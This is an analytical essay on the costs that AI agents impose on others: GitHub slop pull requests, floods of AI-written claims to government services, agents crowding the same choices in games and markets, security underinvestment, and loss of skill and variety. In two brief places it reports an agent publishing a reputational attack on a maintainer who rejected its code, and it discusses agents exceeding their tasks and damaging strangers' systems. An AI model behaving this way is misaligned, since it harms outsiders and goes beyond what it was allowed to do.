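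Strangers send code as well as reports. On GitHub, a website where many free software projects keep their code, they propose changes through pull requests, which a maintainer has to review before the changes become part of the program. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests with a title or label that included a term such as "slop" or "ai spam", and found 1,786 after removing false matches. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, and stayed near that level until the data ended in July.

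Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any such pull requests, and two projects accounted for 42% of them. The other projects may have had them too, because the search misses every bad pull request that a maintainer closed without using one of those words. Some of the increase may also come from the word "slop" becoming more popular. The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which had sent only one, so banning repeat offenders would not solve most of the problem.

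Raskin and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis of 294 projects, in which pull requests rose in 2025 and the share that maintainers accepted fell. Acceptance fell more for one-time contributors than for others. This would be expected if maintainers had lost a way of recognising serious newcomers, but it would also happen if newcomers' code had got worse.

Projects differ over how much AI to allow. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars, a rough measure of popularity. Of these policies, 78% permit contributions made with AI, 51% require contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% require a person to be involved. Codeberg, a rival host, has banned contributions generated by language models.

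Matplotlib, a widely used charting library, accepts new code only from people who can show that they understand it. This requirement restores some of the lost effort and screens contributors well, since anyone who understands a change can easily explain it. Curl has a blunter rule that now limits each contributor to two open pull requests, with or without AI.

Most of these disputes began with people passing on what a language model had written. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), by a matplotlib maintainer, reports that this changed at the project in early 2026, when agents began submitting code themselves. After he rejected one agent's code, it published an attack on his reputation.

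Crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages in bulk, mainly take up machine capacity. Each visit uses a little of the site's computing power and bandwidth, which its owner pays for, and enough visits can slow the site for everyone else. A visit is also a weaker sign than it used to be that a person is reading, who might look at an advertisement, make a donation or correct a mistake. An agent that checks forty shops for its owner adds forty visits and perhaps one customer. Still, website owners have an easier remedy than most, since they can charge or block the crawlers they recognise, as Cloudflare's customers do, while courts have much less freedom to turn people away.

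### Agentic flooding of government services

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for similar surges in the public sector. Agentic flooding, as they define it, occurs when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a service, and the surge substantially strains the service. Their definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots, since most can now search the web.

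They searched 12 countries for affected services in 13 areas of government, such as health, tax and justice. A language model suggested 2,288 candidates, and Schmitz and his colleagues passed most of them on to models that searched for evidence and reviewed it sceptically. A person then checked each case before it entered the dataset or dropped out. To stay in, a case had to meet three criteria:

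- There was a plausible way for AI to make requests to that particular service easier.
- Official statements or other good sources showed a change in demand that fitted this explanation.
- A government body or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions, less than 4% of candidates, met all three criteria. The third criterion excluded the most candidates. Government officials made the attribution in 58 cases, and in the other 26 it came only from outside sources. Justice and legal services had the most cases (19), followed by complaints to regulators (10) and benefits (9).

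Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and half of the cases showed both. Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits and social insurance, experienced both. Some of these courts had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely attribute the rise to claims written with AI. Some letters they received ran to over 4,000 pages, which would take a judge about 67 hours to read at a minute a page.

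Shah and Levy found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in the share and average length of US federal cases in which people represent themselves. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests because of a surge in AI-written ones.

In 87% of the cases, the mechanism was text generation by language models, and a person usually handled the rest of the process by hand. Schmitz and colleagues saw no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own, perhaps partly because such agents are hard to spot. An official can recognise the style of a machine-written letter, but a form filled in by an agent may look like any other.

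Most of the people involved acted in good faith. A few did not, such as applicants in Brazil who claimed disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. There were also organised campaigns, including mass challenges to names on American voter rolls.

These figures cannot show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Schmitz and his colleagues searched only for positive cases, so the percentages describe their collection and not public services in general. They have figures on volume for only 25 of the 84 cases, and some of those series began to rise before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Demand also changes with the economy and the rules. An official with a growing backlog may find AI a convenient explanation. Schmitz and his colleagues answer that officials and outside observers in many countries would all have had to make the same mistake independently. That is a fair reason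 to believe AI contributes to some of the surges, but it doesn't show how much. The dataset may also miss many real cases because nobody has publicly blamed AI for them.

So far the strain has been moderate. Public servants report overwork and ask for more money, but Schmitz and his colleagues judge the effects modest compared with those of earlier mass campaigns of public comments. They expect the greatest risk in places such as courts and tax offices, where a successful request is worth a lot of money and making one used to be too complicated for many people.

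### Who gains when claims get easier

The widower's twenty-page form is an example of what Schmitz and his colleagues, following a standard account, call "administrative burdens". The term also covers the effort of learning the rules and the distress of dealing repeatedly with officials. AI can reduce all of these burdens, for instance by working out which benefits a person qualifies for and drafting the application.

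Earlier technologies had similar effects on a smaller scale. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports went up by 33%. More reports mean more work for a city, but its residents are better off if it repairs more broken street lights as a result.

It is hard to tell whether the extra claims in the German courts are a gain or a loss. There is no evidence that claimants' chances of winning have improved, but more people may still be winning. If 30 in every 100 claims used to succeed and the success rate has stayed the same, a 55% rise in claims would take the number of successful ones from 30 to about 46. Sixteen more people would get what the law owes them, but there would also be 39 more unsuccessful claims and a longer wait for everyone. If the extra claims were all hopeless, the courts would have more work and nobody would have gained. The dataset does not record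 how many of the extra requests were valid, and a full account of the external cost would need that number.

Valid claims also cost money, and some governments tolerate or deliberately keep procedures that discourage them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on the share of entitled people who have claimed in the past. If agents raised that share, the government would have to find more money or make the benefits less generous. The payments are transfers, but a cut would hurt existing claimants, including those who never used an agent.

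Governments responded explicitly to flooding in 56% of the cases, mostly with small measures such as guidance on using AI. The more substantial responses were of three kinds, each with a drawback.

| Response | Cases | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make requests harder | 14 (17%) | Japan blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation | Keeps out people with valid requests too |
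| Redesign the service | 13 (15%) | South Korea introduced a way to verify case numbers in civil claims | Larger reforms take years |
| Process requests with AI | 21 (25%) | Brazil improved its detection of fake medical certificates | The law often restricts automated decisions |

The quickest response is to make requests harder to file, because an office that already takes payments can raise a fee almost at once. But fees and mandatory in-person appointments are likely to deter poor or disabled people with good claims before they deter a company that files claims for profit. Many places also prohibit charging people to apply for welfare. The Netherlands responded more narrowly to a surge in objections to property valuations. It stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of request, which made filing them less profitable but left homeowners free to object.

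Schmitz and his colleagues think such barriers would stop most flooding, and they expect governments to rely on them because nothing else works fast enough once a surge has begun. They recommend preparing now by finding the most exposed services, settling which responses are legal, and adding digital identity checks where possible. With those checks, an office could limit the number of requests per person. A limit would stop someone from filing 500 claims but would hardly affect the widower claiming his heating allowance, provided he could manage the identity check. It would not help with a single 4,000-page letter, and in 34 of the 84 cases requests had become longer or more complex but not more numerous.

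## Harm from agents that act alike or exceed their task

Some costs of agents are harder to notice than the reports curl's maintainers can count each day. A deployer who tests an agent learns how well it works on its own. If a thousand other deployers run agents that react to the same news in the same way, all the agents may do badly even though each did well in its trial. An agent can also damage someone else's business or data while doing its work, and its deployer has little reason to look for losses that other people will bear.

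### The two-road game

Suppose thirty agents read that a certain plumber has the shortest queue in town. If they all contact him, his queue becomes the longest. If they all foresee this and avoid him, he sits idle while the other plumbers get too many calls. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied this problem with a congestion game, in which the value of a choice depends on how many others make it.

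In one game, fifty commuters choose every morning between two identical roads. A road takes 20 minutes, plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of commuters who use it. If 25 take each road, everyone travels for 60 minutes. If 47 take the same road, they travel for about 95 minutes and the other three for about 25.

All fifty commuters were agents running on the same small model, GPT-5.4 mini. Each agent knew the rules, the road it had taken and its travel time on each of the previous five days, and that morning's traffic broadcast. Ezaki and his colleagues tested four versions of the broadcast, each in ten runs of 60 rounds.

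| Broadcast | Average travel time | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all changed roads every morning |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes | About 70% took yesterday's quicker road |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | Split almost evenly |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers might switch to that road | 95 minutes | About 96% used the same road and left the other nearly empty |

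One sentence of warning added about half an hour to the average trip. Because of the warning, the agents expected a rush to the emptier road and kept avoiding it, even though they were stuck in traffic every morning. The ten runs with the warning continued to round 100, and none recovered.

In the boiler example, the homeowner gained from the enquiries that wasted the plumbers' time. Here, an agent that stayed on the crowded road lost time itself and also made the others, as a group, lose time. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent that switched would cut its own trip by 69 minutes. It would also save 1.6 minutes for each of the 46 agents it left behind and add 1.6 minutes to the trip of each of the three on the other road, a net saving to the others of another 69 minutes. A toll on the crowded road would only strengthen an incentive to switch that the agents were already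 ignoring.

The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning also made agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the emptier road more often, but it added only about three minutes to the average trip for Haiku and five for Gemini. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, trips with the warning averaged 70 to 75 minutes. Newer models are not always better. Agents running on GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road in all ten runs, including the five without the warning. All the agents had instructions to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess one another.

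Giving agents different information shortened the average trip. In groups of twenty, it took 95 minutes when all received the tip and the warning, 71 when all received yesterday's travel times, and 65 when five received the warning and fifteen the travel times. The five who avoided the emptier road offset some of the others who rushed to it.

### Who loses the time

People playing the same game spread out even when they all received the same broadcast. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people for twelve groups of twenty, and the average trip took about 62 minutes whether the group received travel times or the tip with the warning. The groups stayed close to balance because some people regularly took the road in the tip and others regularly avoided it. Only 11 of the 120 people who received the warning followed the tip in fewer than a tenth of the rounds, compared with 98 of 100 agents.

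Another 240 people then shared the roads with agents in 24 mixed groups, all of which received the tip and the warning.

| Group of twenty | Agents' average trip | People's average trip | Everyone's average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 15 people | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 67 minutes | 57 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 80 minutes | 44 minutes | 71 minutes |

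The people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. Under the rules, with fifteen agents on one road and five people on the other, each agent's trip takes 80 minutes and each person's takes 40, which is close to the actual times. Compared with an even split, the agents together spent about 300 more minutes travelling each morning, and the people together spent about 80 fewer.

If real commuters had sent those agents, the commuters who delegated the choice would have borne the delays, and people who chose for themselves would have benefited. The delays would still be an external cost, because each agent on the crowded road slows the others, but deployers would impose it mainly on one another. Ezaki and his colleagues point out that their experiment assigned the delays to seats in a game and had no actual clients.

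Bystanders may fare worse in other settings. The five people could switch to an empty road and had forty rounds to discover it. If every agent in a town contacts the same plumber, a family with no heating can try another one, unless that plumber is the only one who can repair their make of boiler. In that case, the family has to wait behind all the agents.

The first row of the table shows why a deployer's own trial would miss the problem. Five agents among fifteen people avoided the road in the tip almost every time, yet their trips took no longer than anyone else's. The same behaviour caused harm only when agents made up at least half of the group. Finding this out in advance would require tests with many agents, preferably from several developers. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that no framework yet requires or enables AI companies to test how their agents interact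 with other companies' agents.

### Traders that read the same news

Similar agents do no harm when they are all right. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate the part of an AI trader's behaviour that corrects a wrong price from everything else it does, such as reacting to trends or commentary. When traders' other reactions are independent, they mostly cancel out. When they are correlated, some of their effect remains however many traders there are. If *N* is the number of traders, *σ*² the variance of each one's other reactions and *ρ* the average correlation between them, the variance of the average reaction is:

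(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

As the number of traders *N* grows, the (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* part of the group's variance shrinks towards zero, but the *ρσ*² part, which comes from correlation between traders, stays the same. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and found a variance of 0.021 for a single model, of which 0.010 would remain in a group of any size. If a hundred traders reacted independently, the group's variance would be about 0.0002, so correlation makes it about fifty times as large.

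Models with higher scores on general tests of ability also reacted more alike, whether or not they came from the same company. That result is based on only seven models, or 21 pairs, so it is too early to conclude that better models generally behave more alike.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for a single asset. As AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price moved closer to the asset's true value. This is an external benefit, because other people can trade at a more accurate price. Next, they gave every agent the same commentary, which claimed that the asset was worth 25–30% less than its displayed value. Pricing got worse as the number of agents increased, and when every trader was an agent, the average error was five to seven times the baseline.

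The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so part of this result comes from the agents following instructions. The simulated market also had no one like the five drivers who noticed the empty road. In a real market, a trader who didn't believe the commentary could profit by buying the underpriced asset, which would push its price back up.

There is some evidence of similarity among agents outside this simulation. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites research in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. But *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, found a lack of research on how large numbers of such agents affect a market.

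### The flash crash of 2010

The closest precedent in a real market is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. American share indices that were already down by about 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of its summary.

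At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and soon began to resell them, often to one another. In one fourteen-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Because trading volume was rising, the program sold faster, although few of these trades came from anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. At 2:45 the exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover.

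By that time the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell them used programs that paused automatically after a sharp price movement. Pausing was sensible for each firm, since the prices might have been errors, and a firm that tested its own pause would have found that it worked. But so many firms withdrew or cut back together that some shares had no serious buyers left, and trades went through at prices as low as one cent and as high as $100,000. The regulators' staff concluded that the market can absorb the loss of one participant, but a crisis can develop if many leave at once.

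The 2010 flash crash is weaker evidence about the danger of shared models. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) describes a cascade of "unrelated" algorithms and concludes that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. Bart Chilton, then a commissioner at the CFTC, also saw "no one culprit" in *Crash Cart* (2010). So programs without a common origin can still cause harm together, and following similar rules, such as stopping trading when prices plunge, may be enough. Buying agents from several developers would not necessarily prevent that. Agents built on language models might do better because they can consider whether one cent is a plausible price for a share, or worse if they all believe the same false report.

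SIPRI's estimate that the crash cost about $1 trillion is misleading as a measure of the loss to society. Most prices had recovered by about three o'clock, and the buyers gained what people lost by selling too cheaply. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. An investor who had sold $10,000 of shares for $5,000 would have lost the difference to the buyer, because a 50% drop was too small for the trade to be cancelled. Kirilenko and colleagues think such crashes shake confidence for a time but probably do little to stop markets from allocating resources well.

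### Damage to outsiders

An agent acting alone can harm outsiders. In 2026, for example, an agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer's reputation after he rejected its code. No test of the agent's programming would have revealed the harm.

Losses can be larger when an agent has access to customers' records or to systems that other firms rely on. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it. The model concerns attackers who get in through the firm's AI systems, but similar reasoning applies to an agent that causes damage by exceeding its task.

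Let *α* be the extent of deployment, *D* the spending on security, *θ* the capability of the AI and *μ* the firm's readiness to use it. The severity of the firm's own losses is *λ*. The model then has three parts:

- benefit of deployment: (*θ* + *μ*)*α* − *α*²/2
- probability of a breach through the AI systems: *α*/(*α* + *D*)
- loss to the firm from a breach: *λαθ*

The firm maximises the benefit minus the expected loss minus *D*. More capable AI leads to larger losses in this model because firms give it wider access before they have good controls on that access. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than they needed and only 22% applied access controls consistently. If a firm gave each agent only the access its task required, greater capability would increase losses less, or not at all.

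If *λθ* is greater than 1, the firm's best choices are:

- deployment: *α* = *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*)
- security spending: *D* = *α*(√(*λθ*) − 1)

Suppose a breach costs outsiders *x* dollars for every dollar it costs the firm. The firm ignores the cost to outsiders. Replacing *λ* with (1 + *x*)*λ* in the same formulas gives the best choices for everyone together.

In Choi's example of a financial firm, *θ* and *μ* are both 2, *λ* is 1.25 and outsiders lose as much as the firm does, so *x* is 1. If one unit in the model is worth $1 million, the formulas give these results:

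| | Firm's own choice | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of deployment | 1.84 | 0.53 |
| Security spending per unit of deployment | $0.58 million | $1.24 million |
| Probability of a breach | 63% | 45% |
| Firm's profit | $1.69 million | $0.73 million |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $2.91 million | $0.59 million |
| Net value to society | −$1.22 million | $0.14 million |

The firm deploys AI more than three times as widely as it should and spends less than half as much as it should on protecting each unit. Its deployment is profitable but does more harm than good overall. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because Choi based *λ* on the average cost of data breaches in each industry but assumed the values of *x*. In the retail example, breaches cost less and outsiders lose only thirty cents for each dollar the firm loses, so the firm's choice is much closer to the best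 one and society gains from it.

A firm that fears its own losses deploys less AI, which gives outsiders some protection. With no risk of a breach, the financial firm would deploy 4 units instead of 1.84. Choi also finds that when potential losses are high, a firm may respond to more capable AI by deploying less of it or keeping an older model.

That protection disappears when nearly all of the damage falls on other people. Suppose total losses are the same as in the financial example, but the firm bears a tenth of them instead of half. The best level of deployment is still 0.53, but the firm now chooses 3.5. Because *λθ* has dropped below 1, it also spends nothing on security for its AI. An agent that exceeds its task may well create this situation, since it can damage a stranger's system while leaving its deployer's intact.

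### Why liability suits accidents better than crowding

If the law made the financial firm compensate outsiders in full, the firm would count their losses as its own. It would then choose the lower deployment and the higher security spending per unit without a regulator having to work out the right level of either. If a regulator only limited deployment, the firm would still spend too little on security, and Choi calculates that the limit would have to be 0.26 instead of 0.53 to make up for it.

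Accidents of this kind also suit legal claims, because a particular victim has a measurable loss and often a single deployer decided what the agent could access. The deployer can reduce the danger by restricting access or checking the agent's work.

It is much harder to see who should sue whom on the crowded road. Each of the 47 agents delays the other 46 by 1.6 minutes, and together they delay it by as much as it delays them, so the damages would cancel out if all the owners sued one another. No owner has been obviously careless either, because the same agent would cause no trouble among ordinary drivers. The broadcaster could solve much of the problem more cheaply than any deployer. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with travel times halfway through a run, the average trip fell from 92 minutes to between 67 and 74 after a few rounds.

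Even for accidents, liability does not help victims who never discover what happened, and it has little effect on deployers who could not pay. A bank can compensate its customers for a $1 million loss, but a homeowner whose $1 agent run causes the same loss probably can't, so the people her agent harmed bear most of it.

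## Slow losses of skill, checking capacity and variety

An agent can delete a stranger's files within minutes, but other losses build up over years as many small acts wear down a shared stock, which is something that everyone draws on and that recovers slowly. A town's experienced plumbers are an example. Any household can call on them, and they learned the trade on small jobs. Suppose agents begin to diagnose leaks from photographs and tell householders which part to replace. Each household saves a call-out fee, and an apprentice misses an hour of practice. No single repair makes much difference, but after twenty years the town may have hardly anyone who can deal with the faults that agents get wrong. Training new plumbers would take years, whereas the queue of enquiries to plumbers clears within days once the enquiries stop.

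Delay gives deployers another reason to ignore such losses. People prefer money now to money later, so economists discount future costs. At 5% a year, $1 of damage in 30 years counts as about 23 cents today, because 23 cents invested at that rate would grow to about $1 by then. A government might reasonably use the same rate. But a deployer that will bear only 2% of the damage counts it as less than half a cent. A deployer that wants a 15% annual return would count even the full dollar as about 1.5 cents.

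Discounting shrinks permanent damage much less. If the stock never recovers and the loss is $1 every year from the thirtieth year on, the present value of the loss is about $4.86 at a 5% discount rate. That value therefore depends heavily on whether a lost skill comes back.

### People who lose their AI help

The simplest way to test for lost skill is to give people AI help, then take it away and see how they perform. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, some of whom had unrestricted use of a GPT-4 tutor. These students' practice grades were 48% higher than the control group's, but their exam grades, without the tutor, were 17% lower. A version of the tutor that supported students' own work largely avoided this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

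Performance can drop quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people who did arithmetic or reading exercises. People who used an AI model for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. People don't forget arithmetic in 15 minutes, so part of the drop is probably lost motivation, and it may not last.

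*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to cheap agents. It gave people logic puzzles and made AI help more costly for some than for others. People asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. The price was set at random, but people chose whether to ask, so those who asked more may have been weaker players to begin with. Wu and colleagues tried to allow for this by estimating each person's ability before the AI became available.

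Evidence from real work is scarcer. Customer-support workers kept part of their productivity gains when their AI system broke down, which suggests they had learned something from it. The most discussed evidence of a loss of skill comes from Budzyń and colleagues' study of 19 experienced doctors at colonoscopy clinics in Poland. The clinics had introduced a program that points out possible growths, but the doctors still did some procedures without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the three months before the program arrived, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 they did without the program.

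That is a worrying fall, but the study was not randomised. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections, including that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of such a program (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

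| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval around the final rate is roughly 23% to 31%, so a fall of five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one, remains possible. These doctors also had little reason to depend on the program, because it had not helped them find more polyps. Doctors may lose skill after using AI, but this is not yet established and deserves larger trials.

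### A model of skill that wears away

*When AI performs, what remains?* points out that most of the evidence covers individuals over minutes to weeks. Only models cover the skill of a whole profession over decades. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which people maintain by exploring, for example by making their own diagnosis and testing alternatives.

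Let *a* be the intensity of AI use, *s* the amount of exploring and *z* the stock of ability, each between 0 and 1. Then:

- exploring: *s* = *s*₀ − *αa*
- change in the stock: *ηsz^γ*(1 − *z*) − *ρ*(1 − *s*)*z*

Here *s*₀ is how much people explore when they use no AI, and *α* is the amount of exploring that AI replaces. In the second formula, the *η* term is the ability people gain by exploring, and the *ρ* term is the ability they lose through routine work. When *γ* is greater than 1, ability is easier to build where plenty already exists, as when apprentices can learn from experienced people.

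Users and society then weigh the same two things differently:

- what users maximise: *B*(*a*) + *β*ᵤ*F*(*z*)
- what is best for society: *B*(*a*) + *β*ₛ*F*(*z*)

Here *B* is the immediate benefit of AI, and *F* is the future value of the ability that remains at that level of use. The weights *β*ᵤ and *β*ₛ represent how much users and society, respectively, care about *F*.

Battu assumes that AI replaces exploring, that *γ* is greater than 1, and that users give the stock less weight than society does. The model implies that the stock collapses once AI use passes a threshold, that it may not recover when people give up AI, and that people use too much AI. The third result nearly restates the third assumption, since people who undervalue something will use too much of whatever destroys it. The threshold and the failure to recover are more substantial findings, but they depend on *γ*. If *γ*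 is less than 1, the stock recovers smoothly.

Battu illustrates the model with invented numbers, which put the threshold at an AI intensity of 0.58. Working through the formulas with those numbers gives these results:

| | No AI | Best for society | Users' own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of AI use | 0 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Ability that remains | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Immediate benefit | 0 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
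| Future value to society | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Total value to society | 0.53 | 1.20 | 1.04 |

Users give up all of their ability for the immediate benefit, and society loses 13% of the value it could have had. This outcome is still worth about twice as much as having no AI. Recovery also looks easier in this example than "collapse" suggests. The stock would recover from any level above about 0.05 if people stopped using AI, but only from levels above 0.29 if they cut their use to 0.5.

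Battu did not fit the model to data, and different numbers in it would give different results. The results reverse if AI makes people explore more, as it might if it asked for their diagnosis before showing its own. An experiment could test the central idea by bringing several groups to the same level of AI use through different routes. If they then did equally well on new problems, only current use would matter and there would be no stock to protect.

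### Public answers on Stack Overflow

An answer on a public website is available to everyone, unlike a programmer's skill, which belongs partly to her. On Stack Overflow, programmers post questions and others answer them for free. Someone who asks an AI model instead may get an answer sooner, but the next person with the same problem cannot find that answer.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied over two million questions from 2020 to 2025 to see which kinds disappeared. They cite earlier research that found participation fell on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia after ChatGPT came out, but did not fall comparably on Reddit, where people go mainly for company. For their own study, they had an AI model rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python programming. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before ChatGPT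 to about 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from about 15% to 54%. The decline in basic questions was concentrated in popular subjects, where AI models had plenty of material to learn from.

Han and colleagues describe this as an erosion of collective knowledge, but the site probably already had answers to many of the easy questions that people no longer post. Losing another question about how to write a loop does the public little harm. Hard questions matter more, and people may be posting fewer of them even though their share has grown. If a site went from 100 questions a day to 25 while the advanced share rose from 15% to 54%, the number of advanced questions would still fall from 15 a day to 13.5.

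### Why checking does not get cheaper

The capacity to check machine work is a shared stock as well, because it depends on experts who take years to train. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes the problem with two cost curves:

- cost to automate a task = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- cost to verify the result = expert's wage × time until mistakes show ÷ expert's experience

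If computing power grows fourfold, a task that cost $40 to automate costs $10, but verifying it costs the same as before. A more experienced expert who works twice as fast but earns two and a half times as much per hour raises the cost of a $60 check to $75. The time until mistakes show varies widely, since a faulty program may fail at once and a bad investment can look sound for years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* counts this waiting time as a cost because someone remains liable for the result throughout.

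The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do for less than a person's wage, minus the share that people can afford to verify. If those shares are 60% and 45%, the gap is 15 percentage points. This can understate the amount of unchecked work, because agents may be unable to do some of the tasks that people can afford to verify. If only 35% of tasks fall into both groups, agents could do 25% of all tasks with nobody checking.

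Experience is scarce partly because people gain it through the routine work that agents now take over. A firm that stops hiring trainees saves their wages and can still recruit experienced checkers from its competitors, until they stop hiring trainees too. Experts also reduce the future need for their own work when they turn their knowledge into training data. One remedy is practice done only to learn, such as law students' mock trials, which AI could make cheaper and more realistic.

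The gap widens largely because of how the formulas are set up. Computing power lowers the cost to automate but does not appear in the cost to verify, so the formulas rule out AI making checking cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* defends this by counting any check a machine can do as automation, and by warning that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the AI they check. This worry is reasonable, but the argument is theoretical and does not show how fast the gap is growing in practice.

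Some small-scale evidence suggests that AI help does not teach people to check claims for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that people who discussed news items with an AI model believed less misinformation at the time but became worse at spotting fake items on their own. Their ability to recognise real items did not change.

People may also let the capacity to check decline because nothing has gone wrong lately. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) treats this capacity as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped to maintain it. In the model, people judge the risk of a serious AI failure by how often they have seen one. If they start with an estimate of 30% a year and lower it by a tenth after each year without one, their estimate will be about 10% after ten years. As their estimate falls, they rely more on AI and reason less for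 themselves, which raises the true risk.

This result depends on people learning only from failures that have happened. Meng acknowledges that someone who understood the whole system would not necessarily feel safer after a quiet year. The result also depends on people's growing confidence encouraging AI use more than any decline in AI quality discourages it. Patience helps in this model because people who give more weight to the future use less AI, but even patient people ignore the part of the loss that falls on others.

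### When many people draw on the same ideas

Variety is valuable because an idea is worth less when many other people have had it. A slogan may be excellent and still fail if three competitors use something similar. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, measure this kind of crowding by comparing pairs of ideas. A program gives each pair a similarity score from 0 to 1. If *κ*ₕ is the average score for ideas from two different people and *κ*ₐ is the average for two ideas from the same AI model, then:

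- excess crowding: *Δ* = *κ*ₐ − *κ*ₕ, or zero if people's ideas are at least as similar
- diversity ratio: (1 − *κ*ₐ)/(1 − *κ*ₕ)

The comparison with people matters because people also repeat one another. People's slogans for a new smartphone scored about 0.60 on average, and GPT-5.4's scored about 0.93. Excess crowding was therefore 0.33. The diversity ratio was 0.18, so the model's slogans had less than a fifth of the variety of people's. Azad and Baten tested three models on slogans, short stories and unusual uses for everyday objects, and all nine diversity ratios were below 1.

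To turn crowding into a cost, they assume that when *X* other people use the same model, each user loses this fraction of the value of being distinctive:

1 − e^(−*XΔ*)

For GPT-5.4's slogans, the loss is 28% with one other user and 96% with ten. Each new user makes everyone else's slogans less distinctive, so the cost works like congestion. These losses are calculated from the formula, not observed. Azad and Baten sampled slogans directly from the models, whereas real users pick the suggestions they like and rewrite them.

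Much of the crowding also comes from giving the model the same plain instructions every time. Instructing GPT-5.4 to write as people with different personalities raised its diversity ratio for slogans from 0.18 to about 0.93. The ratio also depends on how similarity is measured. For unusual uses of objects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.31 when the program compared meaning in general, but 0.72 when Azad and Baten counted only whether two answers proposed the same use.

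*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews a much wider range of research and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Text from language models varies less in style than human writing, and college application essays written by models resemble those of affluent applicants. Variety of style has also declined on Reddit and in scientific writing. Sourati and colleagues describe a loop in which models favour common ways of expressing ideas, people adopt them, and later models are trained on the resulting text. They fear that this will narrow how people think as well as how they write.

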